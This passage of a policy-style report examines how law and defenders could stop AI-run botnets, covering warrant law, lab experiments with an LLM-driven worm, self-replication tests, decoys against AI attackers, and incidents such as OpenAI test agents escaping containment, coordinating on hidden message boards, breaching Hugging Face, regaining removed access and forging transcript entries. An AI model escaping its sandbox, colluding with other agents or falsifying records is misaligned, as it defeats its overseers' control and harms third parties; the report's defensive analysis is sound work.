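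Rule 41 has not kept up with this practice. It allows officials to search storage media remotely and to "seize or copy" information, but does not mention deleting a program or resetting a router. Prosecutors can argue that deleting malware counts as seizing it, but that argument is harder to make for adding a firewall rule to keep an intruder out.

Legal scholars cited by Wilde and Landi doubt that such operations would survive a serious challenge unless Congress passed a law to support them, because Rule 41 is only a rule of procedure. One critic says that removing malware under a criminal warrant stretches the idea of a warrant "beyond recognition". These are opinions, and judges have kept approving the operations. But judges approve warrants after hearing only from the government, so their approval is weaker evidence of the rule's limits than a contested ruling would be.

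### Privacy, mistakes and bystanders

The FBI changed thousands of privately owned routers in April 2026 without telling the owners first, as iTnews reported in *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*. Privacy advocates' basic objection is that government agents enter the computers of people who aren't suspected of anything, and the owners learn of it afterwards, if at all.

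The Department of Justice replied that the commands collected none of the users' content, that officials had tested them extensively on the affected router models, and that any owner could undo the changes with the reset button. MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped with the testing, and in the 2021 Hafnium operation an outside expert checked the method first. These are real safeguards, but the government chose the testers, and no owner could object in advance. In the Moobot operation, the Department also warned that a reset would restore the router's default password and leave it open to reinfection unless the owner changed the password.

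Wilde and Landi note that it is unclear whether the government would have to pay if a command broke a hospital's router. They still support these operations, because warning people often isn't enough. Many small organisations have neither the money nor the staff to fix their systems, and in 2024 the German government counted more than 17,000 Microsoft email servers that still lacked security updates. This argument is strong for machines that criminals already control, but weaker for those that are only vulnerable, because their owners may have reasons to delay an update.

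The best-known harm to bystanders came from a civil suit rather than an FBI operation. No-IP, a company in Nevada, lets people give a fixed name to a home computer whose internet address keeps changing. Criminals used some of those names to control malware. In June 2014, without No-IP's knowledge, Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to give it control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft meant to block about 18,000 malicious names and let all other traffic through, but its servers failed to let the other traffic through. No-IP said that millions of legitimate names stopped working, and that it would have blocked the malicious ones if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. The companies settled in July, and Microsoft acknowledged that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes.

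Asking first is risky, because a crooked supplier would warn its customers. But Microsoft could have asked the judge to order No-IP to block the listed names itself. After taking over 3322.org in 2012, Microsoft had reached a similar arrangement that let the owner keep the domain as long as names linked to malware stayed redirected to a sinkhole. Taking over a supplier's whole business without warning is harder to justify when there is less reason to think the supplier is complicit.

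### Why borders slow everything down

Europol and Eurojust can coordinate seizures but cannot order a server offline. National police have to do that under their own country's law, so how much each country's police have to do depends on where the servers are. Dutch police, acting under the authority of the national prosecutor's office, took 80 of the 102 StealC servers seized in November 2026, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*. All 14 Gootloader servers were also in the Netherlands. Cybernews' *Europol disrupts Gootloader, two other major malware operations* lists nine countries that took part in the action.

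Several of these countries have given their police powers like those in Rule 41. Wilde and Landi list British and French laws from 2016 that allow police to interfere with suspects' computers, and a Dutch law from 2019 that also lets them make data inaccessible. Having similar powers does not let police use them in one another's territory. When authorities need evidence or an arrest abroad, they usually send a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and the answer can take months or years, compared with a day for the judge in Miami.

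The European Union has shortened part of this process. Its e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. The regulation covers only evidence, so a French prosecutor cannot use it to shut down a server in Germany.

Police cannot ask a country for permission to search a computer if they do not know where the computer is. An officer who searches a hidden server may learn only afterwards that it was abroad. Some states may tolerate this from friendly police, and if enough stay silent, the practice could gradually become part of customary international law. Wilde and Landi call for agreed criteria instead. American officials have been cautious when they could see where the machines were. The FBI's router operation in April 2026, for example, covered only the American part of a worldwide network.

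A state that shelters an operator can refuse to arrest him, but it cannot protect his .com domain or a server he rents in Amsterdam. Microsoft could win a default judgment for damages against a John Doe in Russia and still have no practical way to collect the money.

### What the orders reach if an AI system is in control

Much of the infrastructure an automated controller uses would be familiar to a judge. In January 2026, Microsoft and police in several countries took down RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual Windows computers to criminals. According to Microsoft, RedVDS customers also used generative AI to find targets and write convincing messages. Reported fraud losses in the United States reached about $70 million in under a year. An AI system running on one of those computers would have gone offline with it, and the court order would not have needed to mention AI. *Microsoft's Cross-Border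 Security Offensive Dismantles Global Cybercrime Networks* (Okeke, 2026) reports that Microsoft also brought its first civil action outside the United States that month.

If the controller uses a hosted model, the provider can close the account under its own terms without waiting for a court, but finding the right account is difficult. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen keys to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers and sold access to others, mainly for making sexual images of celebrities. The keys belonged to paying customers, so cancelling one also interrupted an innocent customer's service. Microsoft got a court order for the domains through which the group sold access. By the time of Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, it could name four of the alleged members. A suit against unknown defendants can thus help identify them, at least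 when people are running the operation.

An order to close a particular account or search a particular server fits existing practice. An order requiring a cloud company or model provider to search all its customers' activity for signs of the controller would be much broader. It would expose the data of many innocent people, and prosecutors would struggle to describe what they were looking for as specifically as a warrant requires.

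Payment accounts are easier to seize or freeze, because prosecutors can already ask a court to forfeit money linked to a crime in a case against the money itself, without convicting its owner. An exchange that holds cryptocurrency can also freeze it. But if the AI system holds the only copy of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, there is no person the police can order to hand it over. They would have to find the key on a seized machine or, if a company issues the currency, persuade that company to freeze the funds.

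Police who seize a server also get any model stored on it, since a stored model is a file. With an open-weight model, however, thousands of people may lawfully have the same file. Having it is not evidence of a crime, so police would need separate grounds to search each computer. Even on a hijacked machine, they would have to make sure the copy did not belong to the owner before deleting it. An order to stop a website from offering the model for download would also raise free-speech objections, since some American courts have treated computer code as protected speech.

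### Who is responsible, and what if nobody is

A person who tells an AI system to break into computers commits the same crime as one who uses ordinary hacking software. In June 2026 the White House told prosecutors to prioritize such cases, but an executive order cannot change what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally.

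Cases are harder when nobody asked for a break-in, as when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird discussed such cases later that month in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). If someone gives a capable system a vague goal and deliberately avoids learning how it pursues that goal, a court might treat them as having known, under the doctrine of willful blindness. If the owner could not have foreseen the break-in, a conviction would be difficult. These are the firm's predictions, and it had found no criminal case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) about hacking that an AI system did on its own.

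Civil law has moved a little further. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system now generally cannot escape liability just because the system acted autonomously. In a suit by Amazon against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon for its users, a judge found that Amazon would probably win some of its claims about unauthorised access. The judge looked mainly at whether Perplexity had continued after Amazon told it to stop, rather than who directed each visit. Alston & Bird report that the judge's injunction is on hold while an appeals court considers it.

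An AI system could build a botnet without any person intending it to. A warrant requires a crime, though not a named suspect, and the CFAA applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally. The provision of Rule 41 that lets one judge authorise work on computers across the country covers only investigations of CFAA violations. The intent requirement would hardly matter at first, since investigators could reasonably suspect that someone was behind the botnet. It could matter a great deal if they ruled that out and then needed another warrant to clean more machines. Forfeiting the system's money would raise the same problem, because a case against the money needs no defendant but still depends on a crime.

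A civil suit might not need proof of a crime, but it would need a defendant. "John Doe" stands for an unknown person, and no American court treats an AI system as a person who can be sued. A victim could sue the company that developed or deployed the system, if anyone could identify that company. An injunction against the company would stop the botnet only if the company could still control the system.

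If judges refused to issue warrants without a human offender, hosting companies, registrars and model providers could still cut off service under their own contracts. No such contract covers hijacked computers, so until Congress changed the law, officials could clean them only with the owners' consent, as they did with Coreflood in 2011.

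## What laboratory experiments show about AI-run attacks

Courts will face a botnet with no human operator only if an AI system can keep one running. To do that, the system would have to break into machines, install working copies of its software, notice when it has lost some and replace them. Published experiments have mostly tested breaking in and copying, and provide much less evidence about noticing and replacing lost copies.

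### A worm that plans its own attacks

A conventional worm, such as Conficker, carries its methods of attack, so defenders can stop its spread by fixing the flaws those methods exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that used a language model to work out an attack for each machine it encountered.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. Each run started from one infected machine and lasted seven days without human help. Over 15 runs, the worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 hosts and put running copies of itself on 20.4. The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 hosts is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3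 vulnerabilities gives 73.8%. The worm could alter its own code, so the researchers did not trust its logs and also checked the hosts directly.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a host succeeded. In most of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. The worm still spread because other copies tried again. Three independent tries at 44% each would succeed at least once 82% of the time. The actual attempts weren't independent, since some hosts were harder than others, but the calculation shows how an unreliable attacker could take most of a network in a week. Reaching half the hosts took about five days, far longer than a worm that repeats one fixed attack would need.

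Three of the hosts had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. Using the published information about them, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders therefore can't assume that a model can exploit only the flaws it learned about in training.

### Running the model on captured machines

Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2025 so that the worm would not depend on a hosted one. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. If the worm captures a machine with such a GPU, it can install the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices can send their requests to that machine. No AI company receives the requests, so none can refuse them, and the victim pays for the hardware and electricity.

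The main runs did not test this arrangement from end to end, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 networks running at once. They instead ran the model on a shared pool outside the captured machines. Each copy sent its requests back along the chain of infection to the machine where the outbreak began, which forwarded them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would probably have left every other copy without a model.

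In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator passwords for hosts with GPUs and asked it to set up the model on them. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. On the same hosts, it launched an ordinary copy, which could rely on an existing model server, in 30 of 32 attempts. Running a model on captured hardware is therefore feasible, though less reliable than copying only the worm.

The paper also claims that disabling any subset of infected hosts would not neutralise the worm, because the surviving copies would share the work and could reinfect cleaned machines. This describes the worm's design, but the 15 runs did not test it, because they measured spread on a network where nobody was removing infections. The claim also cannot hold for every subset, because if defenders disabled all the machines that ran the model, the remaining copies would have no model to direct them. The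 webcams and photo frames that make up a botnet like Kimwolf could not run a model of this size, so an automated controller might depend on a few captured GPU machines, much as an ordinary botnet depends on its C2 servers.

### What the network left out

Every machine in the experiment had at least one planted vulnerability, none ran software to detect intrusions, and all could reach each other. In a real company, the worm would have to find vulnerable machines among secure ones, and security staff might disconnect it before it found many. The experiment shows that a small model, with the right software around it, can exploit realistic weaknesses, but it did not measure what share of a defended network the worm could compromise.

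The worm was also weaker than it could have been because the researchers deliberately left out features for hiding it and used a model that was already old. Many of its attacks failed because of faulty code, so a newer model would probably succeed more often.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after failed attempts or to get around local security controls, so the researchers kept all containment measures outside the virtual machines. If a takedown sent bots an uninstaller, as the FBI did with Qakbot, a copy of an AI-driven worm might detect the removal and try to prevent it, but the experiment did not include an uninstaller.

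### Where agents get stuck

After a takedown, an automated controller would have to recognise that its old plan no longer works. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were often bad at this. The study tested six models on two tasks that involved moving through a simulated corporate network. In some runs a human expert supplied the steps, in others the model wrote its own list, and in the rest it decided what to do as it explored.

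For each combination, the researchers took the run that got furthest. Five other AI models read its full log and judged what had held the agent back and whether it had adapted meaningfully. Switching tools or rewording a command did not count as adapting if the agent still relied on the failed assumption. The table covers the four models with the most complete results.

| Who planned the steps | Judgments of no meaningful adaptation, task 1 | Task 2 |
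| --- | --- | --- |
| A human expert | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The model, from the stated goal | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The model, while exploring | 20 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

That makes 92 of 115 judgments, or 80%, although the judgments cover only 23 runs. Agents repeatedly made the mistake of assuming that the password for one account would work for another, then tried it again with different tools. In the second task, no agent reached the last three of the expert's ten steps. But in one run of the first task, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a failing method of getting passwords, switched to another and reached its goal.

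The failure most relevant to botnets occurred when agents tried to install a program that was supposed to report back to them. Some concluded that the program had made contact just because it had started. An automated controller with this fault would count bots as recovered when it could not command them.

The judges often partly blamed the software around the model, such as checks that accepted weak evidence of success. Better software might fix some of these faults without a better model. Guan and colleagues gave their worm software that forced it to drop an approach after repeated failures, and its many copies could each start afresh. These two features may explain why it got so far with a weaker model. A worm can easily start afresh in a laboratory, but on the open internet each failed attempt could reveal another server or payment account to investigators.

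Lohrasbi and colleagues used models from late 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced, and no human checked the AI judges' verdicts. Their study had no active defender either. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for in a current model than for estimating how often one would fail.

### Tests of self-replication

Other researchers have tested self-replication without the break-ins. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, is one of several tests of whether an agent can obtain computing power, copy a model or its code, start a new instance and keep access to it. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication strictly, requiring the copy to run, persist and work in different computing environments. Its benchmark grades replication and persistence separately.

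Of the two, persistence is closer to surviving a takedown, but the fact that a copy keeps running on one machine does not show that it could replace other copies that police have seized.

Practical problems, such as installing the software a copy needs to run, caused many failures in earlier tests, even for the strongest models. Guan and colleagues had the same trouble and wrote tools that handled most of the installation. With those tools, 88% of successful takeovers led to a running copy, and the model mainly had to fix problems when the tools failed. A low score on a self-replication test is therefore limited reassurance, because a criminal can write such tools once and give them to a model that could not write them itself.

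### Decoys that waste an attacker's effort

An AI agent chooses its next action based on what it reads on the target, so defenders can mislead it with decoys. *Perry* (2025) tested decoys against an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without decoys, the attacker stole data in 2 of 10 trials. With each of three decoy arrangements, it stole nothing in 10 trials and spent about 90% of its commands on the decoys. The wasted commands are better evidence that the decoys worked than the lack of thefts, because an attacker that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing all 10 trials even without decoys.

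Simple decoys may not work on models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is long out of date. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models three tries each at attacking 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities. Decoys planted in advance, such as misleading files and hidden instructions, made no difference. The researchers' own system, also called AgentSnare, instead creates fake files and records as the attacker explores, and tracks what it has already shown to keep the details consistent.

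| Defence | Successful break-ins, out of 60 model–application pairs | Attacker's actions spent on the decoy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29 | Not applicable |
| Decoys planted in advance | 29 | Not measured |
| Cowrie, a scripted imitation of a server | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, which uses AI to write replies | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 carried out 24 of the 29 break-ins that occurred without a defence, so the result depends mainly on those two models. AgentSnare also protected all 15 applications from an attacker built to recognise decoys, which broke into three of them when there was no defence. The real applications stayed open to attack throughout, so the protection depended entirely on the decoys keeping the attackers occupied.

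Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used decoys to identify attackers. If a visitor used a planted password, opened a fake page or attacked a part of the application that the defence had marked as risky, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8's break-ins to the real applications fell from 26 of 40 runs to 5. The researchers also tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using by late August 2026. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model, its break-ins fell from 20 of 40 runs to none, although only 31 of the 40 runs with the defence were valid. On 20 applications that were not used to design the defence, they fell from 15 to none.

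ARTEX often broke into the copy instead, so the defence redirected working attacks without preventing them. The analysis used only one run per task and defence, and Roh and colleagues did not compare the decoys with blocking the same visitors. The router's task was also unusually easy, because each attacker had its own entrance to the application. On the internet, an attacker who switched to a new address, for example through a residential proxy network, could start again as an unknown visitor.

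Ordinary security may provide most of the protection. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) first tested a server that leaked a real access key, and a small AI model stole its records in 20 of 20 sessions. Closing the leak cut the thefts to zero. Replacing the real key with a fake one did too, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than closing the leak, but in 19 of 20 sessions it exposed the attacker and the system cut off its access. In an exploratory trial that left the real leak open, the agent ignored the decoys beside it. In another, a legitimate AI agent took the fake key and lost its access. Ghifiardi used two models small enough to run on his own computer, so a stronger attacker might behave differently.

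These defences protect only organisations that set them up, which the owners of hijacked cameras and routers will not do. For a botnet, the nearest equivalent would be an imitation bot, like those Saito and Stringhini connected to their copy of Cutwail's server. An AI system that used its bots' reports to decide on repairs might waste effort on machines that defenders control. AgentSnare's results make this worth trying, though misleading a controller about its own network is a different task from distracting an intruder.

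### Telling which AI system is attacking

Investigators also want to know whether an attacker is a person or an AI system. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions like those in *LLM Agent Honeypot* are generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. Such instructions also reveal the trap to the attacker.

The new traps require an attacker to supply information before it can get the passwords it wants. In one trap, it must name the model it is using and write a change log entry. The researchers compare the entry with samples from known models, since each model has characteristic wording. Other probes test the software around the model, for example by leaving a request unanswered and timing how long the software waits for a reply.

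Using names and writing together, Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The probes identified the right software out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names no longer helped identify the model, but the writing still did. The tests included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, so they are more current than most of the attack experiments.

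The experiment measured how well the traps distinguish one AI system from another, so its accuracy figures don't show how often they would misidentify a person as a model. A person could also paste in text written by a model. The traps may be more useful once investigators suspect an AI system, because identifying the model would let them find out whether it has a provider they can ask for help.

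### What a test of recovery would need

No experiment described here measured recovery from a coordinated takedown. To measure it, researchers could let an AI system run a botnet of isolated machines, then remove its servers and domain names at the same time. They would record how long the system took to regain contact with its bots, how many it regained and how much it spent on new infrastructure. In some runs they could also remove the machines running the model, to find out whether losing the model does more damage than losing the C2 servers.

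A test of whether AI helps a network recover from a takedown would need to compare it with a human operator and with an ordinary script that switches to a backup server. Human operators have brought booters back within a day of a seizure, so a quick recovery would not by itself show that AI had made a difference. Researchers should also repeat the takedown on the same network, because an AI system might recover the first time by using a backup its designers had prepared. The second takedown would show whether it could find a new one itself.

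## What incidents involving AI systems show about stopping them

In most of the best-documented attacks involving AI systems, a company cut off the AI or the attacker's access to it, and police did less than they did against botnets such as Emotet. None of these cases tested whether an AI system could rebuild a network after a coordinated takedown, but some include smaller recoveries after defenders blocked or removed something. The table orders five cases by how much of the work the AI did.

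| Case | Who noticed | What defenders cut | How long it took | Part played by police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | X and government investigators | Two domains and the fake accounts | 27 months after the operators began buying infrastructure | Led the operation |
| Storm-2139, 2024–25 | Microsoft | Domains that sold access to AI models | About five months from discovery to lawsuit | Microsoft prepared criminal referrals |
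| PromptFlux malware, 2025 | Google | Accounts and other assets linked to the malware | Not published | None reported |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | The attackers' accounts | About ten days | Received information from Anthropic |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Hugging Face | The agents' access, and later the model | About two days for the access, ten more for most copies of the model | Received a report from Hugging Face |

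### AI as a tool

In July 2024, the US Justice Department seized two domain names behind a Russian propaganda operation on X (Ostiller, *US announces moves against Russia-linked bot farm aimed at spreading disinformation*, 2024). The bots in this "bot farm", as the department called it, were fake social media accounts, not infected computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, an editor at RT, a Russian state broadcaster, organised the development of software that used AI to invent the people behind the accounts, many of them supposedly American. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led a group that used the accounts to spread government messages.

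The takedown targeted the domains and accounts the AI software used, not the software itself. The software needed email addresses to register accounts on X, and the operators had created them on two domains bought from an American provider. Seizing the domains should have stopped the software from registering more accounts that way. Investigators also got a warrant to search 968 accounts, and X suspended those it had not already removed. The operators still had their software and could buy other domains, so American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a description of how it worked to help other platforms recognise its accounts. Prosecutors again targeted websites rather than AI in a later case, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* announced the seizure of 32 domains behind a Russian campaign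 that used AI-generated content.

Microsoft had direct access to the AI models in the case of Storm-2139, the group that used stolen customer keys to sell access to models on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024. If it had cancelled one key, the group could have stolen another, but the domain seizure that followed Microsoft's lawsuit affected all of the group's customers at once. Microsoft reported that some members began blaming one another after they learned of the case.

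### Malware that queries a model

In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence team described malware that queries a language model while running. PromptSteal, which Google attributed to hackers from Russian military intelligence, queried a model for commands to collect information and documents from computers in Ukraine. PromptFlux prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google considered PromptFlux experimental, found no sign that it could compromise a victim's network, and disabled the assets linked to the malware.

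A program that calls a hosted model usually needs a key that identifies a customer. If every copy of the program contains the same key, an analyst who captures one copy can find the key and report it to the provider, which can cancel it and cut off all the copies from the model at once. The provider may also have a record of every request made with the key. Like a sinkhole's records, these could help identify infected machines, since each request comes from an infected machine or from a server that relays requests for several of them.

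A company that never uses a particular AI service can block all traffic to it, and a request to that service from an accounting computer would be suspicious. Blocking the service and spotting suspicious requests both get harder as more of the company's ordinary software starts to call the same models.

Cutting off malware's access to a model stops only what the model was doing. Without Gemini, PromptFlux would be ordinary malware whose code no longer changed. An operator can also include several keys or switch providers. PromptSteal used Qwen, an open-weight model run for users by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. PromptSteal's operators could have moved the same model to their own server, where Hugging Face couldn't shut it off.

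Criminals have also used AI to replace C2 infrastructure that defenders had blocked. The security company Trend Micro describes a fraudster, known as "bandcampro", who controlled infected machines through tunnels run by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. When firewalls and antivirus programs began to block the tunnels, he decided to change the design. He had an AI agent study the old system and summarise it in a two-page file in plain English.

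A person noticed the blocking and chose to rebuild, so the AI was still helping an operator. But arresting that operator might not remove the knowledge of how the network works, because anyone with the two-page file and a similar agent might be able to continue. Trend Micro considers the method easy for other criminals to copy.

### Attackers who leave most of the work to agents

Anthropic noticed a cyber-espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to an attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the scanning, break-ins and sorting of stolen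 data.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could do this because every instruction passed through its servers. A company under attack, by contrast, would have seen connections from unfamiliar machines, with no obvious sign that they all depended on one AI provider.

The figure of 80 to 90% comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the transcripts behind it, or the addresses and malware samples that would have let other security teams look for the same attackers. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so its work was not always reliable. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but its members could still open new accounts or switch to another model.

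The security company CloudSEK describes a criminal who used agents in a similar way. He gave a fleet of them tasks over the messaging app Telegram, and they carried out intrusions unattended, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and collected passwords. Many of the targets were cryptocurrency businesses. CloudSEK's evidence came from the operator's working directory, which contained his command history and transcripts of the agents' sessions. No outside investigator has confirmed the findings, but these records are better evidence than an inference from an attacker's typing speed. They also suggest a weakness of such systems, since agents tend to produce detailed records of what they did and why, which anyone who gets hold of the machine can read.

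### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents that could issue commands on a computer, without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The models escaped their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems by combining software flaws with passwords other people had left exposed online. No person had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

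METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

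According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated machines), and their command and control moved automatically between public services. Control of the attack therefore did not depend on one server. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four outside accounts on four services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also used public text-sharing and screenshot websites without breaking into them.

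Another security company, HiddenLayer (2026), found two public code repositories that the agents had used as dead drops, where one party leaves data for another to collect. HiddenLayer's monitoring had recorded the repositories' contents during the incident, but the company seems to have learned their purpose only later.

This arrangement, with several channels running at once, resembles the backup channels that some botnets keep on public services. An attacker that can switch to a new service within minutes may do so before the company running the old one reads a complaint.

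### What ended the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several suspicious signals. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents had begun taking data from its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and METR's transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

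The attack was already weakening by then. A large share of the agents' runs had ended at the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators METR identified. METR does not know why. The agents had also found little of use for their test. Because these changes coincided, the incident can't show how much losing the coordinators mattered by itself.

Losing them did not stop everything. On 13 July, agents were still getting into Hugging Face's source code, and they submitted a change that never reached the company's products. One coordinator, which had named itself PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Removing such a coordinator would probably slow a group of agents more than it would disconnect them, because the others could still read the board and give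 one another work.

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing which model was behind it. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not tell whether the model was hosted or open-weight. The measures that worked would have been the same either way.

### Why OpenAI took longer

OpenAI had far more power over the agents than Hugging Face did, but it took longer to realise that it needed to use it. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

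- **26 May:** Around this time, an internal team saw agents using an early message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
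- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **19 July:** A new alert led staff back to ExploitGym.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the agents with the attack on Hugging Face and stopped the tests.
- **23 July:** OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models.
- **29 July:** Staff found and shut down one more version of the model.

OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days after the first alert from its monitoring tool and a week after Hugging Face ended the intrusion. In its first public statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate about the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had published its disclosure three days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

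One reason may be that OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, so warning signs such as a network scan looked like part of the test. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents in early July also did not know that the message board existed or how much it mattered, although another team had seen agents using one in May.

The two companies connected their halves of the attack by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Without that exchange, each company might have treated its half as a separate incident for longer.

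### Agents that regained what defenders had removed

The return of the message board is the closest these incidents come to an AI-run network rebuilding after a takedown. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and blocked some of the methods agents had used to abuse it. On 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents used a different method to create a new board on the same service. Within hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages.

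This was quick, but OpenAI had brought the service back itself and supplied new agents with computing power. A botnet operator gets no such help after police seize its servers. The new agents were not trying to restore an old network. OpenAI says their model was trained during the weeks when earlier boards were in use, so it may have learned the habit then.

On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used them to regain administrator access. They didn't need to hide malware on the machine because they could create new credentials at any time. Takedowns of ordinary botnets also leave things behind, such as the infected files that can keep spreading Sality. But a file that only spreads itself is easier to search for than a key or a note that another agent might understand and use.

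On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 of the storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also cut off most internet access from its research environment and later removed the abused service from that environment. Police can rarely go this far with a botnet, because much of the abused infrastructure belongs to people who still need it.

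### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face recovered many of the attackers' records while it was stopping them. Some came from an outside machine that the attacking agents had taken over and used as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour for four and a half days. Hugging Face used AI agents to decode the records and work out the order of events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

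Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models for its forensic work. This required sending them real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

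METR's experience supports this account. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with METR's analysis too, until OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without them. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to a programme that relaxes such limits for approved defenders, but approval after an attack is of limited use. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an incident, though a small company may have neither the hardware nor the staff to run a large one. Hugging Face did not argue for removing the safeguards.

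Investigators also need to check records made by agents. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These entries were small experiments meant to fool the system that scored the agents' test, but a criminal's agents could use the same trick on human investigators. Hugging Face could at least compare the attackers' records with those of its own systems.

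### What outsiders could confirm

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | METR, from OpenAI's records |
| Safeguards blocked some forensic work | Hugging Face, with a similar experience at METR |
| Five customer datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed | Hugging Face |
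| OpenAI shut down every version of the research model | OpenAI |

METR did not assess OpenAI's response, and it had no access to transcripts from the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main evidence that it found and disabled every copy, which is the claim that matters most for stopping an AI system. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

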